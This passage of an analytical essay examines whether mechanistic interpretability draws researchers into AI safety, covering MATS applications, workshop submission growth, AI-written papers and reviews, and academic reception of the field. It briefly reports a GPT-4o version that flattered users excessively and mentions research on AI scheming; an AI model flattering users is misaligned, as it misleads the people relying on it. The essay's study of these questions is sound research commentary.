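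The fivefold figure also matches Kidd (2025), who wrote in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* that applications were growing by 70 per cent a year. At that rate, they would multiply by 4.9 in three years. A twentyfold rise over the same period would require them to multiply by about 2.7 every year. The winter 2026 cohort, the latest before Transformer's article, drew 1,296 applications, so a twentyfold rise implies only about 65 three years earlier. Transformer may have started from a very small early cohort or used a different count. Fivefold is the safer figure for the period since summer 2023.

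Part of the latest rise may come from the new application process. Under the old one, applicants had to apply to at least one particular stream, and some streams set long tasks. The new general form takes an hour or two and probably attracts people who would not have applied before.

Interpretability probably explains only part of the demand. Kidd reported that applications to BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory AI safety courses, were growing even faster, by 4.7 times a year. Of the 804 people who reached the last stage at MATS in summer 2026, 604 applied to at least one interpretability stream. But 699 applied to a stream on evaluations and 627 to one on control or oversight, so most were open to several kinds of work. This suggests that many interpretability applicants would have accepted a place in another branch. Interpretability may have been just as popular as the other two, since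 it had the fewest streams and the count excludes Nanda's.

### The limit on places

MATS cannot admit everyone who would do well, because good mentors have little time. In winter 2023–24, 95 per cent of mentors surveyed said that taking on another scholar would take time from their own projects, and 20 per cent said it would also take time from their existing scholars.

Money also limits places. MATS could not afford all the scholars its mentors wanted that winter, so it cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which paid for about 18 more places. By the following winter, MATS was more clearly short of money or places than of mentors. Filan and Kidd report that 87 researchers applied to be mentors and asked for 223 scholars in total, when MATS expected to take 80. At current rates, each extra scholar costs up to $43,200 in stipend and computing power, before housing, food and staff.

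Successful recruits can ease one of these limits by becoming mentors, as Conmy did, but this takes years, and a new mentor's scholars still need funding.

When a programme has a fixed number of places, extra applicants only make it more selective. If interpretability persuades a hundred more people to apply and five get in, five others miss out. AI safety gains the difference between what the two groups would achieve with a place, plus whatever the people who missed out still do in the field. The difference may be small. In winter 2023–24, MATS described the applicants who narrowly missed a place as "generally quite talented".

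Extra applicants can also attract funding for more places. MATS has roughly doubled its cohorts since summer 2023. But applications have risen almost fivefold, and the acceptance rate has fallen from about 15 per cent to under 6.

### Whether more choice improves the result

The recruitment argument is stronger if a larger pool lets mentors choose better researchers. MATS (2026) compares applications with the ratings mentors later gave their scholars. The information in the applications explained 8 per cent of the variation in ratings in the winter 2024–25 cohort, and 34 and 26 per cent in the next two cohorts. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in, but not how well scholars did afterwards.

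A simple calculation shows what this means for a more selective programme. Suppose that application scores and later performance both follow a bell curve, and that their correlation is r. If a programme takes the applicants with the highest scores, their average performance will exceed that of the whole pool by

gain = r × i

The gain is in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ. The number i is how far accepted applicants' average score exceeds that of all applicants, in the same units. It is about 1.55 when a programme accepts 15 per cent and 2.01 when it accepts 5.7 per cent. If applications explain 25 per cent of the variation in performance, r is 0.5, the square root of 0.25. Greater selectivity then raises average performance by 0.5 × (2.01 − 1.55), or about 0.23 standard deviations, roughly the difference between the 50th and 59th percentiles of applicants. The lowest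 and highest of the three MATS figures would give gains of 0.13 and 0.27.

The true improvement could be larger, because MATS has ratings only for people it admitted, who had all done well in the application. In winter 2023–24, for example, 40 per cent of accepted scholars had perfect scores on the coding test, compared with 15 per cent of the applicants who took it. A test cannot predict much about differences in ratings among people with nearly the same score, even if it would separate them from weaker applicants. But the calculation also assumes that the new applicants are as good as the old ones. If many apply only because the form is short, the improvement will be smaller.

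Mentors' average ratings also stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from summer 2024 to winter 2026. This gives no sign that scholars were getting better, but mentors may raise their standards as scholars improve.

MATS has argued for strict selection for a different reason. It believes that a few exceptional people will account for most of its impact, so finding one more of them matters more than slightly raising the average. If that is right, interpretability could be worth using in recruitment because it attracts a few outstanding researchers who would otherwise have ignored AI safety, even if cohorts grew no larger. Those researchers would barely change a cohort's average ratings.

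## Acceptance at machine-learning conferences and journals

Many MATS scholars worry that their publication record will hold them back in AI safety, and publications matter even more in universities. Machine-learning researchers publish most of their main results at conferences, not in journals. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, universities hire, promote and give tenure (a permanent post) based on these papers. Doctoral programmes also consider them when choosing students. So a young academic who enjoys interpretability still has to consider whether she can publish it.

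The best-known general conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Authors submit a paper to the main track, several researchers review it, and a more senior researcher weighs the reviews. These conferences reject most papers. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the main track accepted 24.5 per cent of 21,575 submissions in 2025. ICLR (2026) accepted 27.4 per cent of 19,525 submissions, but authors withdrew 5,042 of these. It accepted 39 per cent of the papers that received a decision.

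### *Distill*

Olah first tried to get academic credit for interpretability by helping to found a new journal, *Distill*, which launched in March 2017. Writing in *Distill* at its launch, Nielsen (2017) described articles that would let readers work directly with machine-learning models on the page. Conventional venues expected a PDF. *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, also in *Distill*, objected that researchers who made interactive diagrams often got no credit unless they also wrote a "proxy paper" about them.

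*Distill* accepted visualisations of neural networks and plain explanations of known ideas, and did not require either to beat a benchmark record. It had the formal features of an academic journal so that universities would take its articles seriously and other researchers would cite them. The editors called it an adapter between traditional and online publishing.

Distill (2021) announced in July 2021 that the journal would take no new work for a year, and it has not reopened. Olah and three colleagues drafted the announcement, which said that the editors no longer believed their original theory. In their experience, open-minded institutions took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and the journal's name did not persuade conservative ones. They had also come to think that authors lacked time and design skill more than a place to publish. Authors often spent over 100 hours on a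 Distill article. The editors gave some early articles more than 50 hours of help, and then had to decide whether to accept them. The editors were volunteers, and several burned out.

The editors gave no figures on their authors' careers, so their verdict on academic credit is an impression. It is still believable, because they had spent years hoping the opposite was true.

*Distill* helped create the community that now recruits people. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe's timeline, Olah's team first used the term "mechanistic interpretability" there in March 2020. The team moved its work to a website run by Anthropic at the end of 2021, and the report on induction heads appeared there in March 2022. Beginners on courses like ARENA now reproduce a result from that report, which Anthropic published itself. Interpretability could evidently attract people without a journal's approval, although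 academics who needed credit for their work still had to get it elsewhere.

### Older academic venues

Academic interest in interpretability is older than the mechanistic interpretability community. Computational linguists held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, on what language models learn internally, in November 2018. In July 2020, one of their main conferences had its first track for interpretability and analysis. The track had its own reviewers, so by then a student could submit an interpretability paper to people who knew the subject.

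As these dates show, some academics already accepted interpretability research before safety-minded researchers took it up, and the two groups have not always got on. Advocates of the recruitment argument sometimes credit the safety-minded researchers with winning academic acceptance, but conferences would probably still publish a good deal of interpretability research if AI safety had never taken it up.

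Members of the mechanistic community later held their own workshop at MIT, and ICLR accepted a paper that described itself as mechanistic interpretability. In 2024 the community got its own workshop at ICML, and a regional workshop began in New England. The second regional meeting, NEMI (2025), took place at Northeastern University in Boston.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop

The community's main academic event is the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which took place at ICML 2024, NeurIPS 2025 and ICML 2026. Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026) describe the workshop's growth in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*. As the workshop's programme chairs, they had access to every submission and review.

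The workshop received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. The last increase took only seven months. The 2025 workshop drew over 600 attendees, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the next one, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. This is the organisers' own figure, and they had a reason to advertise it, but it is consistent with the number of submissions.

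In 2026 the workshop had room for only about 200 posters, or one for every four submissions. The chairs did not want to reject good papers for lack of space, so they accepted some as virtual posters, which authors present online instead of in person.

Workshops are easier to get into than main tracks. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) invited short papers of up to four pages as well as long ones of up to nine, and a small team that has just finished a training programme can write four pages. Authors can usually submit the same work to a main track later.

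### Submissions written by AI

Arditi and colleagues wrote their analysis because the 2026 submissions worried them. They sometimes read an abstract on a subject they knew well three times and still could not tell what it claimed. Reviewers complained about having to assess papers whose authors had plainly made little effort.

The share of submissions with a single author rose from about 9 per cent in 2024 to 24 per cent in 2026. Over the same period, the share from people who were first author (listed first, and usually responsible for most of the work) of more than one submission rose from 6 to 19 per cent. One person was first author of six papers in 2026.

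A solo author may be a gifted outsider without a mentor, or someone who told an AI system to run some experiments and write them up. To see how much text came from AI, the chairs ran every submission and review through Pangram, a commercial detector. Pangram's chief executive let them use it for free. They closely followed the method NeurIPS (2026) used on its position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments.

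The detector divides a paper into passages, or windows, and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags a window if the probability is above 0.75. The paper's score is then

AI score = flagged windows / all windows

The NeurIPS analysis normally used windows of 250 to 350 words, so a 6,000-word paper would have about 20. If the detector flagged 15 of them as AI-generated, the paper would score 75 per cent. A paper that scores 100 per cent can still include human writing, because the detector can flag a window that a person partly wrote.

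Pangram seems to rarely flag human writing as AI-written. NeurIPS tried it on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before the release of ChatGPT, and none scored as high as 50 per cent. Economists who compared three commercial detectors and a free one also found that Pangram almost never mistook human writing for AI writing, or AI writing for human. In a trial with ten passages, it did not flag text that an AI had only copy-edited. It also missed every passage in which AI had written 20 per cent of the text or less.

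The scores depend heavily on the length of the windows. With the normal length, 42.7 per cent of the 2026 position papers scored at least 90 per cent. When NeurIPS reduced the windows to about 100 words, only 12.7 per cent did. Shorter windows locate AI text more precisely but miss more of it. Ten papers that ChatGPT wrote entirely scored an average of 100 per cent with the normal windows, 91 per cent with windows of 100 words and 62 per cent with windows of 50. A reported share of "AI-generated" papers therefore means little without the window length, although a rise between years is informative if the method stays the same.

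The detector also measures only style. A careful scientist with weak English who asks an AI to write up her own experiments might score as high as someone who delegated everything to one and never read the result.

With these limits, the chairs found that AI-generated writing had become more common at each workshop, especially in single-author papers and papers by repeat first authors. Before review, they also ran automated checks for abstracts that seemed heavily AI-generated and for references to papers that do not exist. A chair read each flagged paper. The chairs rejected 59 of the 801 papers without review because the abstract was incomprehensible or the invented references were especially bad.

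Over 90 per cent of the papers chosen as spotlights, the workshop's top category, had fewer than a quarter of their windows flagged as AI-generated, and papers that read as heavily AI-generated were much less likely to be accepted. So reviewers could still recognise good work, or at least preferred work that a person had written.

But some of the reviewers were using AI too. In 2024 the detector classified nearly every review as human-written. In 2026 it flagged at least one passage in half of the reviews, and all of the text in 17 per cent. AI-generated reviews gave AI-generated papers an average recommendation of 3.82, compared with 3.08 from human reviewers. Twenty-four of these papers received both kinds of review, and the AI-generated one was 1.38 points higher on average. That is a small sample, and area chairs, the senior researchers who weigh the reviews, can overrule a bad one. Still,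 acceptance is weaker evidence of other scientists' respect if some of them did not write their own reviews.

Other parts of machine learning have the same problem. At the NeurIPS evaluations and datasets track, the share of papers scoring at least 90 per cent rose from 0.8 per cent in 2025 to 9.3 per cent in 2026. In a comment on the workshop analysis, someone who helps run the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* said the journal's solo submissions had increased 13-fold in a year.

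### How much of the growth is real

The simplest correction is to leave out all solo papers. In 2024, 91 per cent of the 143 submissions, or about 130, had more than one author. In 2026, 76 per cent of the 801 submissions did, or about 609. Multi-author submissions still rose 4.7-fold, compared with 5.6-fold for all submissions, and solo papers account for a little over a quarter of the total increase.

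A harsher correction also leaves out the 59 papers that the chairs rejected without review and all papers by repeat first authors. These groups overlap, because someone who submits six papers may well have written them alone, but the 2026 figure in the table treats them as separate. The correction removes nothing more from the 2024 total. Both assumptions make the growth look smaller than it was.

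| Left out | 2024 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 143 | 801 | 5.6-fold |
| Solo papers | 130 | 609 | 4.7-fold |
| Solo papers and 59 early rejections | 130 | 550 | 4.2-fold |
| Solo papers, early rejections and repeat first authors | 130 | 398 | 3.1-fold |

Machine learning as a whole was growing quickly in the same period. In *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, a forum user called root gives 7,304 submissions for ICLR 2024, so ICLR submissions grew about 2.7-fold in two years. Even the lowest estimate of the workshop's growth is slightly higher, and the ICLR figure still includes any AI-written papers.

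Interpretability therefore probably gained ground, though by less than the raw numbers indicate. This is uncertain because the correction doesn't remove AI-written papers with two or more authors. New workshops also grow as people hear about them, and some papers sent to this one would previously have gone to BlackboxNLP. The number of different people who submitted would measure recruitment better than the number of papers, since one author can now produce so many.

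Organisers have begun to limit submissions, which could affect newcomers. Under the journal's new rule, a paper with more authors uses less of each author's annual allowance, so a person who always works alone can submit two papers a year, or four if they also review or edit for the journal. For its 2027 conference, ICLR allows most people 20 papers but allows only one from "new authors", a category based on where they have published before. A beginner with one careful project loses little under either rule. Arditi and colleagues also suggest publishing the names on rejected papers, as ICLR already does, to make authors take more responsibility. This might deter careless authors, but it might also deter a nervous student trying a new field.

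### The main tracks

A busy workshop is good evidence that a community exists and that people will travel to meet it. It is weaker evidence of what other scientists think of the subject, because the organisers chose it and many of the reviewers already work on it. In a main track, an interpretability paper competes with papers on many other subjects, including robotics and statistics.

For ICLR 2026, root counted 689 submissions whose authors chose explainable AI as their primary area. They made up 3.5 per cent of the total, compared with 7.7 per cent for alignment, fairness and safety. These categories are rough, because an author who looks inside a language model might file the paper under language models, and much of explainable AI has little to do with catastrophic risk. An online list of accepted work, *NeurIPS 2026 Interpretability Papers*, is also mixed. It includes a study of flaws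 in sparse autoencoders, the feature-finding tool that Nanda's scholars criticised, and methods for explaining networks that process graphs.

Keywords are even less help. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists the eight most common ones, and interpretability is not among them, although the eighth appeared on only 65 of about 5,500 papers. Interpretability is also missing from the top eight in its *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*, where the eighth appeared on 329 papers. But the website counts "Reinforcement Learning" and "reinforcement learning" as separate keywords, so interpretability could be fairly common and still miss the list because authors write it in several ways.

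A broader, automated survey covered all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR from 2019 to 2026, ICML from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model read each title and abstract and classified 2,328 papers as AI safety. Interpretability was the largest group, with 657 papers (28 per cent of safety papers and 1.2 per cent of all papers), followed by alignment training with 457. The 1.2 per cent figure understates interpretability research as a whole, because the survey counted explanation methods without a clear safety purpose separately.

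The survey supports the suggestion in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* that interpretability suits academic venues. It found only 55 papers on evaluations of dangerous capabilities, 26 on policy and governance and nine on AI control. The difference would matter to a student who needs conference papers, but part of the difference has other causes. AI control is a young subject, governance researchers publish elsewhere, and companies and institutes publish many evaluations as reports. Other safety subjects also do well, with 298 papers on making models robust against attack and 286 on finding ways to attack them.

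Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026. Interpretability contributed to this rise, but most of the safety papers were on other topics, so it cannot be the only reason AI safety became publishable.

Interpretability could have many papers at a conference because many were submitted, so a high count doesn't show that reviewers favour it. If ICLR had accepted the 689 explainable-AI submissions at its average rate, about 189 would have got in. Chance would typically move that number by about 12 either way, so a total above 215 or below 165 would suggest that reviewers treated the subject differently. Anyone could check this, because ICLR publishes its rejected submissions along with the accepted ones.

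Few accepted papers receive the highest honours. ICLR 2026 chose 223 for talks, about 4 per cent of those it accepted, and ICML also selects some papers for talks. One of those at ICML 2026 was about induction heads, the components that ARENA participants look for in their first weeks. The paper found that repetitive material in the training data, such as computer markup, helps models form induction heads, and it proposed a way to make them form faster in models of different sizes. Reviewers can clearly admire this kind of work. But a method that speeds up learning is useful to anyone who wants a more capable model, and some safety researchers distrust academic prestige because it rewards such uses.

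### Whether papers bring people in

Conference papers could bring outsiders into AI safety. For example, a professor might see that her students can publish on the subject and agree to supervise work on it, or a doctoral student might happen to attend a workshop on it and change topic.

The automated survey offers some indirect evidence, because it checked safety papers for links to a list of AI safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16 per cent. Most researchers who now publish on safety at these conferences therefore seem to work outside these groups. The survey missed some links, for example when authors thanked a mentor deep in an appendix, but it would have had to miss a great many to change this conclusion.

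Some of these outsiders may have come to safety after reading interpretability papers, but others may have just given their existing work a more fashionable name. The 16 per cent figure covers all safety papers, so it may not hold for interpretability. Many academics probably took up the subject after ChatGPT made language models famous, regardless of what the safety community was publishing.

Authors from both sides do work together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, as well as from Harvard, MIT and Northeastern. But the university researchers are not necessarily outsiders to AI safety. Max Tegmark, one of the MIT authors, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and was campaigning about the dangers of AI years before the term "mechanistic interpretability"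 existed.

A researcher could settle part of the question with publication records. They could take everyone who had a paper at the 2024 workshop, remove those with earlier safety work, and see what the rest published over the next two years. Some would have moved on to evaluations or AI control, and some would have stayed in interpretability without mentioning risk. Authors from BlackboxNLP in the same year would make a useful comparison, because they also study the insides of language models but mostly come from computational linguistics. If the first group moved into other safety work more often, that would fit the recruitment argument, although its members might have chosen their workshop because they were already curious about safety.

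Acceptance may do more for people who already work on AI safety. In the automated survey, MATS was the leading organisation on 48 main-track safety papers, more than any other. A scholar with one of these papers can apply for a doctorate or an academic job without giving up safety research. Someone whose best work is an unpublished evaluation may find that harder, even if the evaluation was more useful.

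## How academic researchers received the new community

A professor can admire a paper on induction heads and still think that people who worry about AI catastrophe are cranks. If many academics take that view, interpretability has gained respect without doing much for AI safety.

### Two communities

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?*, academics and newcomers studied the same language models separately for several years. Both writers come from natural language processing (NLP), the academic study of how computers handle human language. They therefore tell the story from one side, though they discussed the paper with Chris Olah and Neel Nanda. They think "mechanistic interpretability" now has four meanings.

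| Meaning | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds the internal causes of a model's outputs |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the mechanistic interpretability community |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models |

A linguist might find that a model's internal activity differs between singular and plural nouns. If she never alters that activity to see whether the output changes, her work is mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not in the narrow technical sense. Whether it is mechanistic in the narrow cultural sense depends on how she entered the field, because Saphra and Wiegreffe assign a paper to the mechanistic community if its lead authors came in through that community or through AI alignment.

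Nanda applied these categories inconsistently in his 2022 guide to the field. He classed activation patching, the method beginners use on the Mary-and-John sentences, as mechanistic, but put the 2022 paper he credited with the method in a different category. Two other groups had already applied the method to neural networks in 2020.

The word "mechanistic" made more sense in computer vision, where it started. In 2020 most machine learning research was about vision, and over three times as many papers at ICML that year cited the main vision conference as cited any of the main NLP ones. Interpretability researchers in vision mostly used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's output, and many researchers had begun to doubt them. Olah chose "mechanistic" to set his work apart from these maps. In 2021 his team switched to language models, where NLP researchers had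 been doing similar work since about 2016.

The people who followed Olah's team into language models mostly came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. Many joined because they feared that AI could cause human extinction. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Many NLP researchers did not know the community existed, and the newcomers may have mistaken the NLP researchers' silence for a lack of interest.

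Some of this separation was deliberate. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in academic venues. According to Transformer, he usually heard three reasons: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were busy and nobody wanted to.

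### Why academics adopted the label

Once the newcomers began publishing at conferences, many NLP researchers started to call their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe jokingly attribute this to students needing advisors, funders needing grant recipients, and free pizza.

They give some evidence for each part of it. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, said that mechanistic interpretability was what most excited people who had not yet started a doctorate. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, had given millions of dollars in grants for this research. The pizza refers to student societies at elite universities, where people discuss mechanistic interpretability and existential risk over meals.

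This is roughly what we would expect if the recruitment argument were right, since students and money did change professors' behavior. But an NLP professor could attract the same students by changing little more than the name of her research. She would not need to believe that AI might cause a catastrophe or to supervise a project on evaluations.

Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular. They think that if AI safety researchers lost faith in it, many of the newcomers might leave and some of the money would go with them, but others would continue out of scientific curiosity. Interpretability would then remain a respectable academic subject with little connection to AI safety.

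### The complaint about earlier work

As the two groups met, NLP researchers complained on social media that the newcomers were reinventing old methods. Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher who works on AI safety, made the same criticism at length in *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (2023). He had often heard people in the community advise beginners to start projects instead of reading much of the literature. He had also helped write a survey of interpretability with 21 subsections, and safety researchers had done a significant part of the work covered in only four of them.

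One of Casper's examples concerns neurons that respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Olah and his colleagues described such neurons in 2017 and called them "polysemantic" in 2020. They used "superposition" for the way a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts overlap. Casper traced the idea back to at least 1989, when a paper described such dense storage as "distributed coding". Yoshua Bengio and colleagues studied a closely related problem in 2012 under the name "entanglement", which became the standard term. In 2016 another group wrote about "polysemous" words whose numerical representations were in "superposition".

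Casper thought Olah's team knew about the research on entanglement, because their 2020 article mentioned it, though without a citation. A 2022 paper from the same circle discussed earlier work much more thoroughly. So the team's main failings were giving too little credit and using different terms. The different terms could still waste other people's time, because a student who searches for "superposition" may never find the papers on entanglement.

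A commenter on Casper's post replied that reinventing and reframing ideas can be valuable. Casper, who posts as scasper, agreed that it can be productive, but said that in this case it had caused "generational confusion and insularity". *Mechanistic?* itself offers a better defence of the newcomers. Earlier researchers had mostly described attention heads one at a time, whereas the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads work together. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that this excited NLP researchers too. The newcomers evidently added something, even if they often failed to acknowledge the earlier work they were adding to.

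The complaint is more serious for sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding features. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Researchers hope that each remaining number stands for one recognisable concept. Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who started out in linguistics, discusses the tool in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), his notes to a comic rap song about interpretability methods. In 2017, a method called SPINE used sparse autoencoders on numerical representations of words, and Potts thinks its creators deserve far more credit.

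He was more troubled by how the community handled criticism. From about May 2024 to March 2025, he recalls, many junior researchers treated sparse autoencoders as the only conceivable approach. Most negative evaluations had little effect until influential insiders agreed with them, and then opinion changed abruptly. Potts has a stake in this dispute, since he works on rival methods and advised the students behind AxBench, a test on which simple techniques beat sparse autoencoders at steering a model's behaviour. A later paper disputes that result. But if he is right about the timing, the community was slow to benefit from academic scrutiny.

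### Whether the two groups read each other

The largest citation study, *From Insights to Actions* (2024), covers the slightly different question of how interpretability research has influenced NLP. It combined a survey of 138 people in NLP with a network of over 185,000 papers. The network included everything published at two leading NLP conferences from 2018 to 2023, along with the papers these cited and the papers that cited them. Researchers in other parts of NLP often cited interpretability work, and the people surveyed thought it was important for progress. But the most influential papers on other subjects cited interpretability findings without being driven by them.

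This is good evidence that NLP researchers already respected interpretability. It does not show whether they read the mechanistic community, which had only begun to publish at conferences by the end of that period. A direct measure would count the references to earlier interpretability research in each group's papers:

cross-reading = share of references to the other group / other group's share of relevant papers

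One way to measure the citation gap is to divide NLP researchers' share of the references in the mechanistic community's papers by their share of the relevant earlier papers. The ratio would be about 1 if the community cited earlier work without regard to who wrote it. If NLP researchers wrote half of the relevant papers but received only 15 per cent of the references, it would be 0.3. Calculating the ratio for each year since 2021 would show whether the gap is closing.

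Other signs suggest that it is, at least among established researchers. Long-standing NLP researchers often speak at mechanistic interpretability meetings. At a BlackboxNLP panel in 2023, Nanda conceded that his community had not made much effort to publish in specialised NLP venues. The main NLP association's preprint rules had discouraged this, but the association has since changed them. Sharkey and colleagues cite *Mechanistic?* and older academic research in their joint review. Saphra and Wiegreffe co-wrote *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* with Fazl Barez, who helped organise the first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop.

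Beginners may still see only the new community's work. In 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe found that popular tutorials often began their reading on language models with work from 2021 or 2022.

### How academics saw AI safety

Academic opinion of AI safety has also improved. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently, most academics dismissed alignment and the people worried about existential risk as "very fringe". Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". But by December 2025, she was calling safety a "super, super hot topic" that brought universities plenty of students.

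Their memories are broadly compatible with a survey from May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) found respondents split almost exactly in half on the importance of artificial general intelligence. So many academics already took very capable AI seriously, but they could still distrust the people on LessWrong. Saphra's comparison suggests that the recruiters put them off at least as much as the subject did.

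Transformer links the change to the spread of the idea that AI could transform society, and does not credit interpretability. AI's progress, which ChatGPT made obvious to professors and students, is the simpler explanation. Interpretability may still have helped by giving them respectable research to do once they were worried.

Hiring decisions could help to separate the two causes. A researcher could compare university departments that hired a mechanistic interpretability specialist with similar departments that hired someone in another part of machine learning. She would count papers on other safety subjects, such as evaluations and AI control, by colleagues who were already there:

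effect = (change where interpretability was hired) − (change elsewhere)

Suppose the yearly number of such papers per hundred professors rose from 2 to 9 in the first group and from 2 to 8 in the second. The new colleague would account for at most one of the seven extra papers, and causes common to both groups, such as better AI, would account for the rest. Departments that were already becoming more interested in AI safety might be more likely to hire the specialist, so the researcher would also have to check that the two groups were following the same trend before the hiring.

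A quicker test would be an experiment in which each professor reads an interpretability paper, a report on what the newest AI systems can do, or something unrelated, and then says whether they would supervise a thesis on AI control. If only the report made professors more willing, interpretability would deserve little of the credit for their interest.

### Sceptics and defenders

Some of the harshest criticism of mechanistic interpretability comes from inside AI safety. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. His 2025 article with Hiscott, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, compares a large AI model to the weather, which nobody forecasts by following every molecule. The model's learned numbers fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind might fill a kilobyte. An explanation a billion times smaller than the model has to leave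 out a great deal, including the unusual cases where danger often arises.

This is a strong argument against hoping to understand a whole model, but a weaker one against modest aims. The Dallas experiment explained one of Claude's answers without having to summarise the rest of the model.

They also think the results have been poor. The AI Frontiers article describes how a DeepMind team spent months finding the components responsible for one task in a large model, but the explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The article also counts the failures of saliency maps, which is a little unfair because the movement took its name to distinguish itself from them.

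Hendrycks favours representation engineering, which starts from patterns of activity across many neurons and changes them to alter a model's behaviour. This approach has also faced the complaint that it rediscovers earlier work. When he and others published a paper on controlling models this way in 2023, Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, called the paper important but said it failed to engage with about five years of earlier research.

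Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that mechanistic interpretability appeals to mathematically minded researchers who want neat explanations, whether or not the research is likely to work. They also attribute much of the attention to Anthropic's leaders and to grantmakers who share their views. If they are right, much of the field's standing could disappear when those funders lose interest.

Potts defended the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, which he wrote in August 2025 for a meeting organised by Anthropic and Goodfire. He was answering objections he often heard, not Hendrycks in particular. He answered the objection that neural networks are too complex to understand by saying that engineers built them and that they should be easier to study than living things, which biologists study anyway. He answered the objection that interpretability never improves a model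 with several examples, including new language model designs that came out of research on induction heads.

One of those designs was H3, the model that had alarmed some AI safety people in 2023 because they feared it contributed to more powerful AI. Potts counted it as a success. Academics may therefore respect interpretability partly for results that many safety researchers wish it had not produced.

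The objection Potts found hardest to answer was that interpretability has not made AI safer. He discussed a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem in its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. Nobody reported that looking inside the model had helped. Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams trying to make it misbehave, while investing in interpretability for the longer term.

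Orgad and colleagues accept much of the criticism and propose a new standard. They call an insight actionable if it guides a decision that people would not otherwise have made and that serves some aim outside interpretability. They judge research by how precisely it specifies the action and how well its authors have tested it. A paper that says only that its findings could inform safety research does badly on both counts, while one does well if it tells developers which internal pattern to remove and shows that removing it works better than giving the model clearer instructions.

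Academic incentives currently reward new methods more than practical uses. A conference can accept a new method with no demonstrated use, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of submissions had at least one reviewer who called the work insufficiently actionable. David Bau, an interpretability researcher at Northeastern University, defends curiosity-driven research because nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues agree that such work has a place, but they warn that a lack of proven benefits has made other machine-learning researchers distrust the field.

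Their standard gives equal credit for making a model safer and for making it perform better. They chose this broader aim knowing that some safety researchers regard better performance as a harmful side effect. Interpretability could meet this standard, and earn more respect at universities, while doing less for AI safety.

### Whether respect has passed to other safety work

There is little evidence that interpretability has drawn academics into other areas of AI safety. Papers on those areas now appear regularly at the main conferences, but AI progress alone could explain that. The joint papers by academics and safety researchers described here are all about interpretability. It would be stronger evidence if professors who first worked with safety researchers on interpretability later joined them on evaluations or AI control.

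Appointments are similarly limited as evidence. By 2026 Saphra had moved from a research post at Harvard to Boston University, and Wiegreffe was at the University of Maryland. Both had published on interpretability by 2019, before the mechanistic community existed, so their careers mainly show that universities value interpretability, not that a department would hire someone who studies AI control.

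Grant money has mostly gone the other way, with AI safety funders paying academics to study interpretability. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large funder of AI safety, and one of its technical safety grants supports Saphra and Isabelle Lee, who both co-wrote *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. If interpretability's standing were carrying over to AI safety, ordinary science funders would start paying for other safety work. Eric Wong, another co-author, has money from a US government health research programme called Safe and Explainable AI, so at least one public funder connects safety with interpretability. But Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that federal agencies have little interest in alignment research.

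The 2022 survey was too early to show whether respect for interpretability was spreading to other AI safety topics. A new survey could separately measure academics' views on interpretability, evaluations, AI control and the risk of catastrophe. If respect were spreading, academics who had come to think better of interpretability should also have come to take the other topics more seriously, by more than their rising concern about AI would explain.

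Other safety research still faces the same suspicion. In 2025 a group of researchers compared studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with flawed experiments on ape language from 50 years earlier. They took the danger seriously, but thought a close-knit community already worried about AI could easily read too much into a model's behaviour.

Potts suspected that the connection with safety was holding interpretability back. He advised the field to do deeper theory, study things people care about, improve more models and "diversify away from AI safety", so that it would meet fewer sceptics and recruit more of his smartest colleagues.

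## Interpretability in the news

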